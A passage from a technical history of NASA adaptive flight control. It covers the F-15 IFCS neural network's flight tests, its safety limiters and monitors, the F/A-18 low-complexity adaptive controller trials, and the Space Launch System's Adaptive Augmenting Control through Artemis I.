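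The pilots also adapted to the trim failure, learning without noticing to move the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. This made the failure seem milder and left the network less to improve. Pilot A, flying without the network both times, rated the failure 5 at first and 3 on a later flight. Bosworth adds in *F-15 IFCS* that the diagonal movement also made it harder for the network to learn, because it links the pitch and roll signals that the network has to separate.

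NASA had challenged the team to show that adaptation improved handling by one full level. Ratings of 1 to 3 are Level 1, 4 to 6 are Level 2, and 7 to 9 are Level 3. For the trim failure, Pilot A's rating improved from Level 2 to Level 1 compared with that first attempt, but did not change compared with the second. Pilot B's roll rating worsened to Level 3.

*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* (Bomben, Smolka and colleagues) also describes a harder task, keeping a gun sight on an F-18 in a 3 g turn. Here the oscillations appeared mainly in pitch. With the stabilator frozen 2 degrees from trim, adaptation worsened Pilot B's ratings for precise tracking from 2.5 to 6 in pitch and from 3 to 6 in roll. With the network on, Pilot A found it easier to bring the sight onto the target, but also noticed a new tendency to oscillate when the stabilator was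 frozen. Two pilots and a handful of runs are too few to establish an average effect, but the ratings show that the same network could help one pilot and hinder another.

### The redesign and the lessons

A follow-on version, Generation 2a, changed five things:

- The compensator's output no longer served as an input to the network.
- Each axis had a single dead zone instead of one for every weight. The roll threshold was an error of 2 degrees per second.
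- The yaw network learned from errors in sideslip.
- Normalization slowed learning during large or rapid commands.
- At every step, the computer multiplied the old weights by a number slightly below 1.

The last change is a form of the sigma modification, since the weights shrink even when the error is zero. At 80 steps a second, multiplying a weight by 0.999 at each step, for example, would halve it in under nine seconds if nothing else changed it.

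With the left stabilator frozen at trim, the largest roll-rate error during banking maneuvers was about 14 degrees per second without adaptation, about the same or worse with Generation 2, and 7 with Generation 2a. The average ratings for precise formation flying were 4 without adaptation, 5 with Generation 2, and 3 with Generation 2a. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive result would need more ratings. All five changes were also introduced at once, so the published comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

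Bomben and colleagues report that the network did not harm the handling of the undamaged aircraft and that sensor noise did not disrupt its learning. But they had difficulty determining how much the network contributed, because the fixed controller could handle much of the simulated damage by itself. An early design with very high fixed gains was so robust in simulation that the network had little to correct. The network became important only after engineers had to lower those gains to avoid structural vibration.

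They also concluded that reducing the coupling between pitch and roll mattered more than they had first assumed, and that this required explicit connections between the two axes in the network. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes add that engineers had no established measure of how much coupling is acceptable. The team recommended using guest pilots, who would face the large failures without having practiced on small ones.

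The team had to tune the direct adaptive controller extensively in a piloted simulator, even though such a controller is supposed to need no advance knowledge of the failure. Bomben and colleagues admit that this "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". A similar objection applies to the Generation 2a results, because the published comparison used the same jammed stabilator that had exposed its predecessor's faults.

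## How the F-15's neural network was limited, monitored and tested

NASA let pilots fly with the learning network without proof that it would always learn correctly. The safety argument was that the aircraft could survive any command the network sent. *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009) sums up the project's verification as limiting the size of the signals the network sent to the flight control computers. This is an early form of runtime assurance, in which a monitor overrides an unverified component before it can break a safety limit.

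### A computer without a spare

The NF-15B's flight control system ran on four computers in parallel, so the aircraft could keep flying if one failed. The network ran on a separate research computer with no duplicate, which engineers call a single-string arrangement. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) explains that this kept the hardware and software simpler but added risk. The research computer's three processor boards did not back each other up, since two ran the experiments and the third handled communications.

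NASA classed the flight control computers as Level A and the research computer as the less demanding Level B. Burken and Larson assumed that the research computer's signals "may go hard over any time". A hardover is an erroneous command that drives a control surface rapidly to its limit and holds it there. The flight control computers had to limit the harm whether the cause was a broken circuit, a programming mistake or a network that had learned the wrong thing.

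This assumption also made up for an incomplete mathematical argument. The network had a proof of boundedness, but Burken and Larson report that the attempt to use Lyapunov methods for verification "was not conclusive". Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues point out in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools for the Certification* that such a proof does not by itself give the size of the bound, which an engineer needs in order to know whether a fuselage will hold.

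### Why the envelope monitor reacted too late

The first safeguard was an envelope monitor. If the aircraft crossed any of the monitor's limits on flight conditions, the monitor disengaged the network and returned the aircraft to its conventional controller. The pilot could use a cockpit display to choose between two sets of limits. The looser set allowed angles of attack from −4 to 12 degrees, pitch rates of up to 60 degrees per second and accelerations along the aircraft's vertical axis from −2 to 5 g. Both sets kept the experiment between Mach 0.55 and 0.95 and between 15,000 and 35,000 feet.

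The project's pilot added his own requirement that no disengagement could change the normal acceleration by more than 2 g, or the sideways acceleration by more than 0.5 g, from trimmed flight.

The envelope monitor failed this requirement in simulation. When engineers inserted a nose-up hardover, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the monitor never tripped because the sideways acceleration stayed below the monitor's limit. Larson and colleagues judged both responses unacceptable.

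The monitor was late because it measured the aircraft's response instead of the command. A hardover first moves the tail, which starts the nose rotating. The rotation then raises the angle of attack, and the extra lift produces a large acceleration. By the time the acceleration reaches 6 g, the nose is already rotating quickly, and returning the tail to its normal position does not stop the rotation instantly. The limit on pitch rate gave little early warning, because at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, a steady pitch rate of 60 degrees per second would produce about 25 g.

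Tighter limits would have tripped sooner but would also have ruled out the maneuvers NASA wanted to fly. The engineers therefore added a second monitor that acted on the network's commands before they could move the aircraft.

### The floating limiter

NASA wanted the network to be able to move the control surfaces through their full range, at their actuators' top speed, without being able to hurt the pilot or the aircraft. Capping the size of the network's commands is the simplest way to limit them, but a cap low enough to make a hardover harmless could also keep the network from compensating for a serious failure.

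The solution was the floating limiter, which ran in the flight control computers 80 times a second. It treated the pitch, roll and yaw commands separately:

1. The computer places a window around the network's command. Within the window, the command can change at any speed.
2. The window moves to stay centered on the command, but only at a limited drift rate.
3. If the command reaches the edge of the window, the computer passes on only the value at the edge. It also signals the network to stop learning and starts a timer.
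4. If the command is still at the edge when the timer runs out, the computer disengages the network and fades back to the conventional controller over one second.
5. A command that reaches a fixed outer limit also causes a disengagement.

The signal to stop learning prevents a form of the windup described earlier, because the network cannot correct an error while the limiter is restricting its command.

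The network's commands are angular accelerations, in degrees per second squared (°/s²), so the drift rate is in degrees per second cubed (°/s³). For a stabilator frozen at its trim position, NASA used these settings:

| Setting | Roll | Pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Window size | 200°/s² | 52°/s² |
| Drift rate before the failure | 1°/s³ | 1°/s³ |
| Drift rate during the transition | 150°/s³ | 50°/s³ |
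| Drift rate after the transition | 500°/s³ | 90°/s³ |
| Time allowed at the edge | 0.25 s | 0.10 s |
| Outer limit | 775°/s² | 300°/s² |

Suppose the pitch command jumps from 0 to 250°/s² before any failure. If the window size is measured from its center to its edge, the computer passes on a command of 52°/s², about a fifth of the erroneous one. The edge drifts by only 0.1°/s² over the next tenth of a second, and then the computer disengages the network.

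In the simulated hardovers, the limiter held the acceleration to about 2.3 g. If that figure includes the 1 g of level flight, as NASA's other plots do, the change was about 1.3 g, which met the pilot's requirement.

The three drift rates suit different times before and after a failure. Before a failure, the network should have little to correct, so a tight limit does no harm. Just after a failure, the command has to change quickly, and later it may have to stay large. *Design of safety monitor schemes for a fault tolerant flight control system* covers the same stages, from engaging the research controller on a healthy aircraft to introducing a simulated failure. NASA allowed three seconds for the transition and tuned the rates in the simulator for each axis and for the type and size of the failure.

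That tuning relied on the failure being simulated. The flight control computers created the failure, so they had the information needed to select the right drift rate at the right time. They would not have that information after a bird strike. An operational version would need a reliable way to detect and identify damage, or a single setting that worked for every case.

The limiter also restricted the pilot, who could pull the stick back no faster than the drift rate allowed. The pilot could still fly a wind-up turn, which tightens gradually, but a sudden pull to avoid another aircraft might have disengaged the network.

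Engineers could change the settings without recompiling the flight software. The new values reached the flight control computers through the research computer, which the limiter was there to guard against. NASA allowed these changes only on the ground and protected the values with a checksum, a number computed from the data to detect accidental changes. If the checksum did not match, the flight control computers locked out the research mode.

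### False disengagements

With the largest stabilator and canard failures, the limiter sometimes disengaged the network within a few steps after it was switched on, or in the middle of a maneuver, usually because of the pitch limit. The aircraft most needed help in these cases, and a network that is learning quickly can produce abrupt commands without being faulty. Burken and colleagues warn that too high a learning rate makes the weights spike, and sometimes change sign, before they converge.

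NASA dealt with these disengagements by changing the test inputs. The first simulations used scripted stick movements, which continued regardless of what the aircraft did. When engineers replaced these with recordings of a human pilot, who compensated for the reduced stability, the problem went away. Burken and Larson still count 14 disengagements by the floating limiter, without saying how many were justified.

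A false disengagement was fairly safe in this program because the damage was only simulated in software, so the pilot could go back to flying an undamaged airplane. On an aircraft with real damage, it would leave the pilot with a conventional controller designed for an undamaged aircraft. In that case, a limiter strict enough to stop every bad command could cause an accident by blocking a good one.

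### Hardovers every half second

For the main safety tests, engineers added a mathematical model of the aircraft's structural loads to the simulation. They flew three demanding maneuvers: full rolls with the stick halfway over, wind-up turns at 4 g, and reversals of a rolling turn at 3 g. They repeated each maneuver with a hardover inserted half a second later each time, until they had covered its full length, and recorded the loads on every run. A 20-second maneuver therefore required 40 runs.

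Loads had to stay within 80 percent of design limit load, the greatest load the structure is designed to carry in service. The remaining 20 percent allowed for errors in the loads model and uncertainty about the adaptive controller. If the load on any part of the structure exceeded 80 percent, NASA did not fly that test condition unless further analysis showed that the scripted stick movements had partly caused the excess. In that case, engineers repeated the runs with recorded pilot inputs and cleared the condition if the loads stayed within the 80 percent limit. The exception was sensible, but it made some clearances depend on how a particular pilot had flown.

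Two simulated hardovers from level flight show how much the limiter reduced the danger:

| Simulated failure | Peak normal acceleration without / with limiter | Peak sideways acceleration without / with limiter | Forward fuselage load without limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canard multiplier of −0.5 | 11 g / 2.5 g | 2.5 g / under 0.25 g | Over 200% of design limit |
| Left stabilator frozen at trim | 8.5 g / 2.5 g | 1.75 g / under 0.25 g | Over 150% of design limit |

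With the limiter on, the forward fuselage loads in both cases stayed well below 80 percent. Burken and Larson also describe a loads monitor, which modeled the loads at 40 locations on the structure and disengaged the network if any load exceeded its design limit.

Testing hardovers at half-second steps can miss the worst moment, because an aircraft rolling at 120 degrees per second turns through 60 degrees between one test point and the next. A finer grid takes more runs. Another option is to search for the worst case directly. Jacklin and colleagues describe a tool called RASCLE that estimates which change in the conditions would reduce stability fastest and tries that change next. This kind of search can find problems with fewer runs, but it can't prove that none remain.

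### From block diagram to aircraft

The hardover tests would have been of little use if the network in the aircraft had behaved differently from the one in the simulation. Engineers designed the network as a block diagram in Simulink, a simulation program that automatically converted the diagram into C code. They ran the same test case on the diagram, on the C code in an ordinary computer, and on the research computer connected to simulated aircraft wiring. The research computer's results never matched the others exactly, because the aircraft's data bus carries each signal as a 16-bit number, which allows only 65,536 values. The engineers accepted differences below a set tolerance.

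They also compared an all-software simulation with one that included the actual research computer, moving the stick and pedals sharply back and forth in both. Other tests covered the data connections, the paths through the code, the jolt when the network disengaged, and the response to deliberately inserted system faults. Pilots flew the simulator with and without failures, and NASA judged all those results acceptable.

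Both the test conductor and a witness marked each formal test pass or fail. Some failures led to new configuration files and then to repeats of selected tests. NASA left other discrepancies in the software because it considered them minor and fixing them would have required a new version.

Engineers later compared the simulation with flight data. They fed it a pilot's recorded control movements from a flight in which the left stabilator froze at trim. Larson and colleagues report that the aircraft's motion and the network's pitch and roll commands matched very well. Only the yaw command, which was very small, differed noticeably. This supports the simulation for a network that is working normally. Its predictions for hardovers have less support, because a hardover moves the aircraft much more violently than the maneuver in the comparison did.

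### Errors that stay inside the window

The floating limiter acts on commands that go too far too quickly, but it does not check whether a command is correct. With the pitch settings in the table, after the transition, an erroneous command could climb steadily at 90°/s³ without touching the edge of the window, reaching the outer limit of 300°/s² after about 3.3 seconds. The pilot, the envelope monitor or the loads monitor would have to catch the error before then.

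An oscillating command is even harder to catch. A pitch command that swings between +50 and −50°/s² stays inside the window at any frequency, because its average is zero and the window barely moves. NASA allowed these swings, reasoning that the command never stayed in one direction long enough to cause trouble. That is reasonable for structural loads, but less so for handling. A pilot-induced oscillation like the one Bosworth and Williams-Hayes reported can occur without any command large enough to trip a limiter.

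Engineers in the control room also watched displays that plotted the network's weights and showed in red any envelope limit the aircraft had exceeded. An engineer could notice a weight climbing toward its limit, as WQ1 did during the repeated pitch sweep, but could not react in a tenth of a second.

The tests therefore support only the claim that a sudden bad command would not overload the aircraft in the maneuvers, failures and flight conditions that NASA simulated. That was enough to justify a research flight in an aircraft that was otherwise working properly. An airline would also need evidence that the network usually learns the right correction, because a network that did nothing useful could pass every hardover test.

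### A confidence interval for the network's output

In *Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems*, Mili, Jiang and colleagues (2004) argue that traditional testing and proof cannot certify systems that learn in operation. Researchers working with the F-15 program therefore developed three kinds of monitor to track the learning itself. None of the three is among the safety monitors that Larson and colleagues describe in the flight control computers.

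Gupta and Schumann introduced the Confidence Tool in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*. It uses Bayesian statistics, a method for updating probabilities as data arrive, to calculate how likely different network weights are, given what the network has learned from. It then computes how much the output would vary across those weights and draws a band that should contain the correct output with 95 percent probability.

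The earlier cruise example, in which steady flight revealed only that two weights added up to 3, shows why this could be useful. Suppose each weight starts as 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the network then takes 100 readings in cruise, each with a random error of 0.1. A Bayesian calculation gives an output of 3 ± 0.02 for further cruising. If the pilot then maneuvers so that the signals become 2 and 0, the estimate is still 3, but the uncertainty grows to ± 2.8, a range that includes the correct answer, 4. The uncertainty grows as soon as the inputs change, before a tracking error builds up.

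Gupta and Schumann tested the tool on a simulated F-15. With no failure, the band widened slightly after a pilot's command and narrowed again as the network converged. When a control surface jammed, both the network's output and the band became much larger. In the most severe case, close to the stability limit, the output oscillated widely and confidence was very low.

Gupta, Guenther and colleagues then applied the tool to the sigma-pi network in a simulated canard failure at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet. The band was narrow before the failure, widened sharply when the canard failed, and was much narrower during the pilot's later commands. Jacklin and colleagues suggest using the band to decide when to start and stop learning. They also suggest that, with some modification, it could guarantee a maximum network error for certification.

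The second use is doubtful because a 95 percent band misses the correct value one time in twenty, even if the statistics are perfect. Under the tool's assumption that errors are normally distributed, the band would have to be about three times as wide to reduce the chance of a miss to one in a billion. That figure would depend on the shape of the distribution's extreme tails, which engineers could not check with a practical number of test flights.

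Another weakness, according to Jacklin and colleagues, is that the tool cannot distinguish a local solution from a global one. Many learning algorithms change the weights in whatever direction reduces the error, so they may stop at a solution that is only better than those close to it. The weights then settle and the band narrows, even though a much better solution exists.

It is unclear whether the tool ever ran in flight. *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools for the Certification of Learning* (Jacklin, 2006) presents a result labeled "Tested on NASA Dryden IFCS F-15", with high confidence and small control errors after a stabilator failure of 2 degrees. The label could refer to the aircraft, its simulator or recorded flight data. Even if the tool ran aboard the aircraft, there is no sign that it could disengage the network.

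### Detecting unfamiliar data

A second monitor checked whether the data entering the network resembled normal flight. Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues used support vector data description, which learns only from normal examples (*An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*). This is useful for detecting aircraft damage, since nobody can collect examples of every possible failure.

In its simplest form, the method finds the smallest sphere that contains all the normal data points. If the sphere has center *a* and radius *R*, a new point *z* counts as normal when

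‖*z* − *a*‖² ≤ *R*².

Normal flight data rarely fill a sphere, so the researchers replaced ordinary distance with a measure of similarity,

*K*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/*s*²),

which is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 for distant ones. The boundary can then follow the shape of the data. A small *s* makes it fit tightly, which catches more abnormal points but also rejects more normal ones. Only the training points on the boundary affect the final test, so the computer does not have to compare each new reading with all the old ones.

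Liu and colleagues trained the detector on 40 seconds of normal simulated flight (800 data points). They then tested it on two ten-second simulations in which a failure occurred halfway through. In one, the left stabilator jammed at 3 degrees, and in the other, the right aileron lost half its surface. The novelty score rose after both failures, but more for the damaged aileron.

The test covered only two failures, and the results do not include a false alarm rate over long flights. Forty seconds of training data covers little of what an aircraft normally does, so an ordinary maneuver missing from that data might look as abnormal as a broken aileron.

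Liu and colleagues proposed using the detector to filter out abnormal or unreliable data before they reached the network. This would rightly stop the network from learning from a broken sensor, but it could also block readings from a damaged wing, which are just as unfamiliar and which the network is meant to learn from. A novelty score alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so the filter would need a separate diagnosis of what had failed.

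### Monitoring the network's convergence

The third monitor, also from Liu and colleagues, tracked whether the network was settling. It calculated the values of four "Lyapunov-like" functions, which should fall as the network approaches a steady state. Because it calculated them only along the path the network was actually taking, it could detect a failure to settle but, unlike a proof, could not rule one out in advance.

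The researchers built these four functions for the Generation 1 network, which never influenced the controller in flight. The network represented its data as a set of connected points, which it moved and relinked to match the pattern of incoming data. The functions measured different aspects of the mismatch between the points and the data. Together they replaced several dozen graphs that an engineer would have had to inspect.

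In the same two simulations, the functions stayed low until the failure, then spiked. They approached zero within about 50 data points, or 2.5 seconds, after the stabilator jammed. They took longer after the loss of half an aileron. The spike indicated that the network's output was temporarily unreliable, and the decline indicated that the network had adapted to the new data.

A low value means that the network fits its data, but it doesn't establish that the aircraft is safe. A network can closely fit data from a faulty sensor and still produce the wrong correction. The monitor is also slow compared with a hardover, for which the floating limiter allowed only a tenth of a second in pitch. Liu and colleagues report tests only on simulator data, and they leave an engineer to decide whether the network has recovered well enough for the aircraft to be safe.

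## Simpler adaptive laws on the F/A-18 and the Space Launch System

NASA next flew adaptive controllers on an F/A-18, with two to four adjustable parameters instead of the 23 in the F-15 network. It then put an even simpler law, with one adjustable multiplier for each axis, into the autopilot of the Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket that launches the Orion crew capsule.

### From 23 parameters to two

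In 2009 NASA asked companies, universities and other agencies what its next adaptive experiments should test. Respondents suggested simple algorithms, which would be easier to verify, and the ways pilots and adaptive controllers affect each other. Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues explain why verification is expensive in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*. Integrators, filters and divisions need protection against bad starting values and division by zero. Learning rates and other tuning parameters can interact unexpectedly. Every input and output needs its own analysis of noise, delay and failure.

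The team flew the new controllers in 2011. The F/A-18's fixed controller used dynamic inversion, as the F-15's had, and the adaptive part added a correction to the pitch and roll acceleration commands. In roll, the correction was

θ*p* + σ,

where *p* is the roll rate. The parameter θ changes the damping, and σ is a push that does not depend on the roll rate. If *e* is the actual roll rate minus the reference model's, the simplest law was d*θ*/d*t* = −γ*ep*, with σ fixed at zero. The pitch law had two damping-related parameters on paper, but the engineers tuned it so that only one had much effect.

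NASA compared three versions:

| Controller | NASA's label | Adaptive parameters | Adaptation law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | sMRAC | θ in pitch and roll | The basic law above |
| Damped | onMRAC | θ in pitch and roll | Adds normalization and the optimal control modification |
| Four-parameter | onMRAC+ | θ and σ in pitch and roll | Also adapts σ |

The simple controller worked well in the simulator when the failure was a change in damping, which θ can cancel. With other failures, or when the pilot moved the stick quickly, some error always remained and the controller kept adapting to it. Eventually the control surfaces reached their speed limits and the loop became unstable. The team developed the damped version to address this.

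NASA simulated all the failures in software. One removed 80 percent of the pitch damping. Another removed 117 percent of the roll damping, which reversed its sign, so a roll tended to speed itself up. A third fed sideways stick movements into the pitch command, and a fourth froze the left stabilator. NASA kept the tests near 240 knots and 25,000 feet, where no combination of control-surface movements could overload the structure and the pilot had enough height to recover. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how the controllers would handle a change in speed.

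### What each parameter bought

Two pilots flew with reduced pitch damping while following another aircraft through a 2 g turn. Without adaptation, one of them had to work so hard to bring his sight onto the target that he lost too much airspeed to finish the task. He rated all three adaptive controllers 4 for bringing the sight onto the target. Adaptation improved the ratings for holding it there little, if at all. With reduced roll damping, all three controllers made it easier to move into a formation position, and the four-parameter version also restored Level 1 handling (a rating of 3 or better) for staying in it.

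The controllers differed more clearly under the stick-coupling failure. In *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues found that the simple controller removed about a quarter of the unwanted pitching, even though it had no parameter for the coupling. It did this by increasing the pitch damping, which made the nose respond more slowly to every command, including the unwanted one. When the pilot next raised the nose on purpose, the aircraft lagged behind its reference model and the controller's parameter moved back. The four-parameter controller could use σ to subtract the unwanted command directly, and it removed about half of the unwanted pitching.

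In precise formation flying, three pilots gave the four-parameter controller the same ratings with this failure as they gave the fixed controller on an undamaged aircraft. Half the coupling remained, so the matching ratings meant that the pilots could easily correct for it. Stick recordings show that they were canceling it by hand, with a little over half the correction they had needed without adaptation.

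The F-15 team had no standard for how much coupling is acceptable. Schaefer and colleagues tried two, a US Army standard for helicopters and a proposal from a US Air Force study that used an F-16. One pilot's ratings fitted the helicopter standard better and another's fitted the F-16 proposal better, so the ratings did not settle how much coupling is acceptable.

With the left stabilator frozen, adaptation greatly reduced the roll error of the one pilot whose tracking data the paper shows, but it hardly changed the pilots' ratings. One pilot gave every configuration the same score for precise flying. The failure was mild enough that the fixed controller could already handle it. The other pilot preferred the simple adaptive controller to the fixed one, but he did not prefer the damped version. That version uses normalization, which slows learning during vigorous maneuvers, so learning suddenly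 sped up whenever his input passed through zero, and the pitch parameter changed abruptly.

Schaefer and colleagues report an improvement of roughly 50 percent for controllers with two to four parameters, averaged over both coupling failures. They say they had no way to measure complexity, but suggest that verification effort probably increases most between no adaptation and the simple controller. If so, reducing the number of parameters from four to two saves less verification work than it seems to.

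### Pilot against controller

Pilots also adapt, and on several flights the pilot's adaptation and the controller's worked against each other. This happened with the four-parameter controller on a healthy aircraft. A test pilot rated it 5 for bringing the sight onto a target, while the other controllers stayed at Level 1. His abrupt pulls on the stick produced brief tracking errors, and σ responded by adding pitch commands. The same stick movement therefore had different effects from one moment to the next. The pilot began to overcorrect, which produced more errors for σ to respond to. He said he "had to back out of the loop a little bit" to let the motion die away.

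This was partly because the team had left the optimal control modification out of the pitch law for σ to test whether normalization alone would keep the parameter well behaved. It did not, and later simulations suggested that restoring the modification would help.

A more severe oscillation occurred with the damped controller when roll damping was reduced. The pilot was flying close behind another aircraft, whose wingtip vortex lifted one of his wings more than the other and caused a steady roll error. Under the basic law, if *e* is constant, d*θ*/d*t* is proportional to the roll rate. Roll rate adds up over time to bank angle, so *θ* rises and falls with bank angle, even though bank angle does not indicate how much damping the aircraft has. The damped law limits this effect but does not remove it.

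At the start, θ had the right value to cancel the failure. A roll in one direction then drove θ toward zero, and the effect of the failure returned. About two seconds later, another roll drove θ to the opposite of the correct value, which doubled the effect, and the pilot and aircraft began to oscillate. The published rating for this case comes from a second attempt, and Hanson and colleagues think the pilot may have flown it more gently because of what happened in the first.

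The same fault appeared in a milder form when a pilot habitually held some rudder against the stick, which also created a steady roll error. The damped controller had restored the aircraft's normal response after the loss of pitch damping, by the usual measure of accumulated pitch tracking error, so it would have passed an acceptance test based on tracking error in the failed axis. But the pilot rated it worse than the healthy aircraft, 5 compared with 2, and reported that the nose traced a figure eight.

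Hanson and colleagues proposed passing every input to the roll adaptation through a high-pass filter, which blocks steady signals. They had already used one in pitch to prevent mislearning in long, tightening turns.

### One multiplier for a rocket

Large rockets are difficult to steer because they are often aerodynamically unstable, they bend, and their propellant sloshes. The autopilot tilts the engine nozzles to keep the rocket pointing the right way. If its gain is too low, the wind can turn the rocket sideways, and if it is too high, the nozzles can shake the structure apart. SLS uses gain scheduling. *Space Launch System Implementation of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (Wall, Orr and VanZwieten, 2014) reports that the design narrowly met its stability requirements.

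Adaptive Augmenting Control (AAC) leaves that autopilot in place and multiplies its output by a number *m*. Orr and VanZwieten, in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, split the multiplier into a fixed part and an adaptive part, *m* = *k*₀ + *k*ₐ, and give the update equation

d*k*ₐ/d*t* = *a*(1 − *k*ₐ/*k*ₘₐₓ)*e*ᵣ² − α*k*ₐ*y*ₛ − β(*m* − 1).

Each term has a separate job:

- The term with *e*ᵣ raises the gain when the rocket strays from its reference model. This error combines the difference in attitude with its rate of change.
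- The term with *y*ₛ lowers the gain when the nozzle commands contain rapid oscillations. The computer filters out the slow part of the command, squares what is left and smooths the result.
- The term with β pulls the multiplier back toward one.

With *k*₀ set to 0.5 and *k*ₘₐₓ to 1.5, the multiplier *m* stays between 0.5 and 2. The equation enforces these limits. When *k*ₐ reaches 1.5, the term that raises it is zero and the other terms lower it. When *k*ₐ reaches 0, the term that lowers it is zero and the term that pulls *m* toward one raises it. Unlike the earlier Lyapunov proofs, this argument needs no assumptions about the rocket, but it proves less because it bounds only the multiplier, not the rocket's motion.

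With β = 0.05 per second, the undisturbed multiplier *m* returns to one with a time constant of 20 seconds. If *ae*ᵣ² holds at 0.05 per second and there is no oscillation, *m* settles at 1.4. If *ae*ᵣ² is ten times as large, *m* settles at only 1.87. Because the effect of past errors fades, the multiplier cannot drift for hours as the one-gain controller did.

Adaptive augmenting control (AAC) takes the idea of reducing gain from the X-15's MH-96 controller. The MH-96 kept raising its gain until the loop was close to instability, whereas AAC returns to a gain that engineers have already analyzed.

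Orr and VanZwieten tested the law in ten simulated cases with the same settings, whereas the F-15's limiter had needed tuning for each failure. On a normal flight, the multiplier stayed near one. When they tripled the aerodynamic moment and added a severe wind shear, the fixed autopilot lost control of the rocket, while AAC raised the multiplier toward 1.5 and kept control. In another case, they lowered the frequency of the rocket's main bending vibration by 30 percent and doubled its strength at the sensor. The fixed autopilot made the vibration grow until the structure would probably have failed, while AAC kept the rocket stable by cutting the multiplier almost to 0.5. The simulations covered only the pitch axis, and the designers chose the failures.

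### Why one multiplier is easier to check

Multiplying the whole command by *m* multiplies the loop's response by *m* at every frequency and leaves its phase unchanged. Engineers can therefore take the gain margins they have already calculated and shift them. Doubling the gain uses up 6 decibels of margin against too much gain and adds 6 decibels against too little. The rocket that Orr and VanZwieten use as an example would have these margins 30 seconds after liftoff:

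| Multiplier | Margin against too little gain | Margin against too much gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 dB | 12 dB |
| 1 | 11 dB | 6 dB |
| 2 | 17 dB | 0 dB |

The gain margins show how far the gain can rise or fall before the loop becomes unstable, so if the loop is stable at the lowest and highest gains, it is also stable at every constant gain in between. With 23 weights, there is no pair of extremes to test, because each combination can change the shape of the response as well as its size.

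The last row shows that the bounds allow a multiplier of 2, at which a rocket that matches its model exactly is on the verge of oscillation. Orr and VanZwieten accept this because the multiplier should reach 2 only if the rocket has become sluggish, and because oscillations would lower the multiplier again. A more cautious program could choose tighter bounds and give up some of the ability to recover.

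A loop that is stable at every constant gain can still become unstable if the gain keeps changing. NASA's engineers therefore applied the circle criterion, a test that covers any variation of the gain within a given range (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023, *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*).

A single multiplier can correct only one kind of problem. It cannot cancel coupling between axes, which σ partly did on the F/A-18, or reverse a command that acts in the wrong direction. Even for a simple loss of effectiveness, its range is modest. A control that has lost 80 percent of its effect needs five times the gain, so a multiplier capped at 2 restores the loop to only 40 percent of its original strength.

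### Testing a component that is usually idle

In 2013, AAC was the only part of the SLS autopilot that had never flown. F/A-18 flights tested it along with the rest of the prototype software (NASA, 2015). The aircraft's computers made the fighter respond in pitch like the much less agile rocket, while the SLS software steered it along a rocket-like arc. VanZwieten and colleagues count 95 of these trajectories, but elsewhere in the same paper they mention more than 100. The scenarios ranged from normal ascents to failures severe enough to make the multiplier change.

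Two further experiments addressed problems from earlier programs. *In-Flight Suppression of a De-Stabilized F/A-18 Structural Mode* (Wall, VanZwieten and colleagues, 2015) describes how engineers deliberately made one of the aircraft's structural vibrations unstable and let AAC suppress it. This is stronger evidence than the imitation ascents, because the vibration was in a real airframe. *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (Hanson, Miller and colleagues) describes an experiment in which a pilot steered, to look for the kind of harmful interaction between pilot and controller that had appeared in 2011.

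The usual checks for a rocket autopilot were poorly suited to AAC. Linear analysis cannot represent a gain that depends on the rocket's own motion. Engineers also run thousands of simulated flights with randomly varied winds, masses and thrusts, but the fixed autopilot handled those variations so well that AAC barely adjusted the gain. The simulations could therefore show that AAC did no harm, but they hardly tested how it adapts.

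From 2014 to 2016, the SLS program and the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, a separate technical group within the agency, assessed the controller more broadly. They widened the random variations, built extreme cases meant to break the controller, and obtained a Lyapunov proof for a modified version of the terms that raise the gain and return it to one. No known proof covered the term that lowers the gain, so they analyzed it with describing functions, which approximate a nonlinear element by its response to a sine wave. That analysis helped them remove some unintended behavior seen in simulation.

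In a detailed simulation, they also measured how far the loop gain could change before the rocket lost control. AAC added an average of 5 decibels to this margin. With bounds of 0.5 and 2, the multiplier can offset at most 6 decibels, so AAC was using nearly all of its authority.

The assessment changed the algorithm. The version that NASA prepared for launch computes the multiplier as

*m* = *H*[limit(1 + *K*ₑ*y*ₑ − *K*ₛ*y*ₛ)],

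where *y*ₑ comes from the model error, *y*ₛ from the oscillations, and *K*ₑ and *K*ₛ are constants. The limit keeps the sum between a minimum and a maximum, and *H* is a filter that smooths the result. The smoothing discourages the multiplier from bouncing back and forth when it reaches a limit. A high-pass filter on the error keeps a large, steady error from holding the gain at its maximum, which is much the same remedy that Hanson and colleagues had proposed for the F/A-18's roll axis. Since these revisions came after 2013, the F/A-18 had flown an earlier form of the law.

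Design took about two years, flight testing one, the special assessment two, and further verification about six. That is a long time for a controller that adjusts one number per axis, though much of the later work followed the rocket's schedule.

### Artemis I and Artemis II

SLS first flew on 16 November 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission. AAC was active until the main engines shut down. VanZwieten and colleagues report that the multipliers generally stayed within 10 percent of one, except in the yaw axis between 110 and 130 seconds after liftoff, when the two solid boosters were burning out and their thrusts differed. Engineers had expected a response there, and it stayed well inside the range their simulations had predicted.

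The roll multiplier moved more than predicted later in the ascent. After the flight, engineers traced this to friction in the bearings on which the engines tilt. Simulations that included this friction also showed more roll activity.

Artemis I is good evidence that AAC does not interfere when a rocket is flying normally. Nothing went seriously wrong with the steering, so the flight did not test whether AAC can save a failing rocket. The evidence for that still comes from simulation and the F/A-18 tests.

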